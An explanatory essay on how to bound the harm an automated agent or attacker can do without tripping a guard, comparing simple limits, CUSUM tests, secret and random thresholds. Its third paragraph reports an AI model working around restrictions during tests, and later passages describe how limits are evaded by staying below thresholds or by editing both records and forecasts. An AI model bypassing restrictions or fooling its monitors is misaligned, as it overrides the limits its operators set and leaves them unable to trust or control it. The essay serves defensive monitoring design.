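The shop can detect underpaid refunds by comparing refunds with orders, or by checking whether refunds bunch at or just below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 dollars, and the shop used to pay 40 refunds a month of 900 to 1,000 dollars and 35 above that, up to 1,100 dollars. If those numbers change to 70 and 5, about 30 customers a month are probably getting too little. The shop can fix this by changing the scoring so that a held request counts as a success if a clerk later approves it. Lowering the limit would only make refunds bunch at the new limit.

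In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported cases in which its model Claude had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. An agent that works around one kind of restriction may well do the same with a spending limit, so the designer of a limit should work out how much harm an agent could do without exceeding it.

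### A bound on undetected harm

If each action can deviate from the correct value by at most d without tripping the guard, then n actions can together deviate by at most

total deviation ≤ n × d

Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a day, and a guard compares each price with a forecast. Honest prices vary around the forecast in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. The guard trips if a price is more than 30 dollars, or three standard deviations, from the forecast. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a limit at this distance causes a false alarm about once in 370 observations, which is roughly every four days here.

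Without a guard, a single purchase could cost the shop any amount. The guard limits the agent's undetected overpayments to 3,000 dollars a day. That still adds up to 90,000 dollars in 30 days, but the shop now knows how fast it can lose money and so how often to audit the account. If it can afford to lose 15,000 dollars, it needs an audit at least every five days.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues recommend judging guards by comparing the most harm an undetected attacker can do per unit of time with the average time between false alarms. They assume an attacker who knows the guard's model and thresholds and always stays below the thresholds. Every guard's detection rate against such an attacker is zero by definition, so it can't help designers choose between guards.

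### Lowering the bound with CUSUM

The 30-dollar limit treats every purchase separately, so it doesn't react if the agent overpays by 15 dollars every time. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S of the deviations and subtracts a small allowance b at each step:

new S = max(0, old S + deviation − b)

The guard trips when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b keeps ordinary variation from building up, and S never drops below zero, so a long run of cheap purchases can't offset later overpayments. With b = 5 and τ = 50, overpaying by 15 dollars each time raises S by 10 per purchase, and the guard trips on the sixth. A second sum tracks prices below the forecast in the same way.

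The bound on harm follows from the formula. Each purchase raises S by at least its deviation minus b, so after n purchases S is at least the total deviation minus nb. If the guard hasn't tripped, S is at most τ, and therefore

total deviation ≤ τ + nb

That gives 50 + 100 × 5 = 550 dollars for the first day, compared with 3,000 for the simple limit. The table also includes a CUSUM with a smaller allowance. The last column shows how often each guard trips if suppliers raise their prices by an average of 2.50 dollars and nobody updates the forecast.

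| Guard | Most that can go undetected in one day | In 30 days | False alarms | After a small honest price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple limit of $30 | $3,000 | $90,000 | One in 370 purchases | One in 281 |
| CUSUM, b = $5, τ = $50 | $550 | $15,050 | One in 465 | One in 139 |
| CUSUM, b = $2.50, τ = $80 | $330 | $7,580 | One in 368 | One in 84 |

When the forecast is right, CUSUM reduces the possible loss by more than 80 percent without causing more false alarms. But when the price rise makes the forecast slightly wrong, both CUSUMs trip three to four times more often than before, while the simple limit trips only about a third more often. This happens because CUSUM can't distinguish a small legitimate change from a small manipulation.

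Over long periods, the allowance matters more than the threshold because the agent can overspend by the allowance on every purchase but by the threshold only once. Lowering τ from 50 to 40 dollars reduces the possible loss by only 10 dollars and raises false alarms from one in 465 purchases to one in 168. But if a clerk resets S after an alarm without finding the cause, the agent can overspend by the threshold again.

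Updating the forecast from recent purchases would avoid many of these false alarms, but the forecast would then follow a slow series of overpayments, as a usual value does when it is based on too short a history. Thresholds that adapt to conditions have a similar weakness. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) models a detector whose threshold widens during disturbances and tightens when the power grid is steady. The wider threshold should reduce false alarms, but it also allows more harm to go undetected during disturbances.

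### Tests on real equipment

Urbina and colleagues tested both kinds of guard on a room-sized water treatment plant. One tank closed its inlet at a water level of 0.8 metres and overflowed at 1.1 metres, so a false reading had to be at least 0.3 metres too low to cause an overflow. They ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. With a test that judged each reading separately, the attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so tight that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented any spill with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is probably tolerable if an operator can quickly check the tank's level.

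CUSUM also did better on data from a large US water utility and in simulations of a power grid. In the grid simulations, a prediction model that included the control commands reduced the possible deviation by about a factor of ten compared with one that used only past measurements.

In another part of the plant, the guard could only delay the damage. The equipment there is at risk if the water's pH, a measure of acidity, drops below 5. With each of the three prediction models, an undetected attack could eventually push it that low, but this took over five minutes with the best model and less than three with the other two. A limit on the rate of harm therefore needs a second check that runs before the harm becomes serious, such as a manual measurement every few minutes.

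The bound also fails if the guard doesn't measure the harm, or if the harm grows by itself. Urbina and colleagues point out that someone who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the measured deviation at zero while the plant becomes unsafe. In the shop, an agent that could edit both the price records and the forecast could do the same. If an agent puts the wrong bank account in a supplier's record, that one small change misdirects every later payment.

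For some systems, the calculated harm from an undetected attack has no upper limit. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) notes that engineers then have to measure the harm differently before they can look for the controller settings that minimise it.

### Secret, random and layered limits

Keeping a limit secret is an obvious way to make it harder to game. Banks set confidential thresholds for reviewing transactions, usually below the public $10,000 threshold. Jensen and colleagues looked for bunching just below two such confidential thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank where Jensen worked, and found none. The pattern of transactions also stayed the same when the bank changed a threshold. In simulations, their method detected smurfing (splitting transactions to stay below a threshold) when it affected 0.5 percent of transactions, and in the larger of two datasets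 when it affected 0.1 percent.

This is good evidence that criminals were not using the exact thresholds on a large scale. It doesn't show that the bank was catching them, because a cautious launderer can keep deposits far below any plausible threshold. Secret thresholds can also leak, and Jensen and colleagues cite several cases in which bank employees helped launderers.

Nershi suggests screening transactions at random, with a probability that depends on their size. This method doesn't depend on keeping a number secret. Suppose an exchange checks 5 percent of trades below 1,000 dollars. A customer who makes two such trades has about a 10 percent chance of being checked. Someone who splits 100,000 dollars into trades below 1,000 dollars needs at least 101 of them, and has an over 99 percent chance of being checked at least once. Random screening works only if each check is thorough enough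 to reveal the rest of the scheme.

The threshold can also be random. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, switch between several thresholds at intervals, choosing the probability of each to balance false alarms against the harm from attacks. An attacker who stays just below the highest threshold will eventually exceed a lower one. But the guard would also sometimes block an honest user's action that it had allowed before.

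Layered limits cover different weaknesses and can all be public. With b = 5 and τ = 50, CUSUM alone would allow a single overpayment of up to 55 dollars, so the 30-dollar limit is still worth keeping. Together, the two would cause a false alarm at most about once in 206 purchases. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check of whether deviations look random. Honest errors fall on both sides of a good forecast, so by chance only about one in a million sequences of 20 purchases would consist entirely of overpayments. This check prevents an attacker from continually pushing in one direction, which reduces the damage an undetected attack can do.

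Secrecy is a problem for honest users, who need to know the limits. Citigroup's staff could have split their order in advance if their software had checked the exchange's limit, but they could not have planned around a secret one. Secrecy also rules out specific error messages, which made AI agents far less likely to retry blocked actions in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the limits that block actions and keep only the checks that lead to a review secret or random. If the shop publishes its 1,000-dollar limit and a procedure for larger refunds, honest staff don't have to guess. The shop can then have a clerk review a random 2 percent of the smaller refunds after paying them, so that the reviews delay nobody. With a CUSUM, the shop can also publish the rule but hide the current value of S. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*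 (2017) points out that an attacker has to know this value exactly to do the most damage without being detected.

The shop should still calculate its worst loss as if everyone knew every limit. If it could survive that loss, it wouldn't depend on keeping the limits secret, though secrecy might still add some protection.
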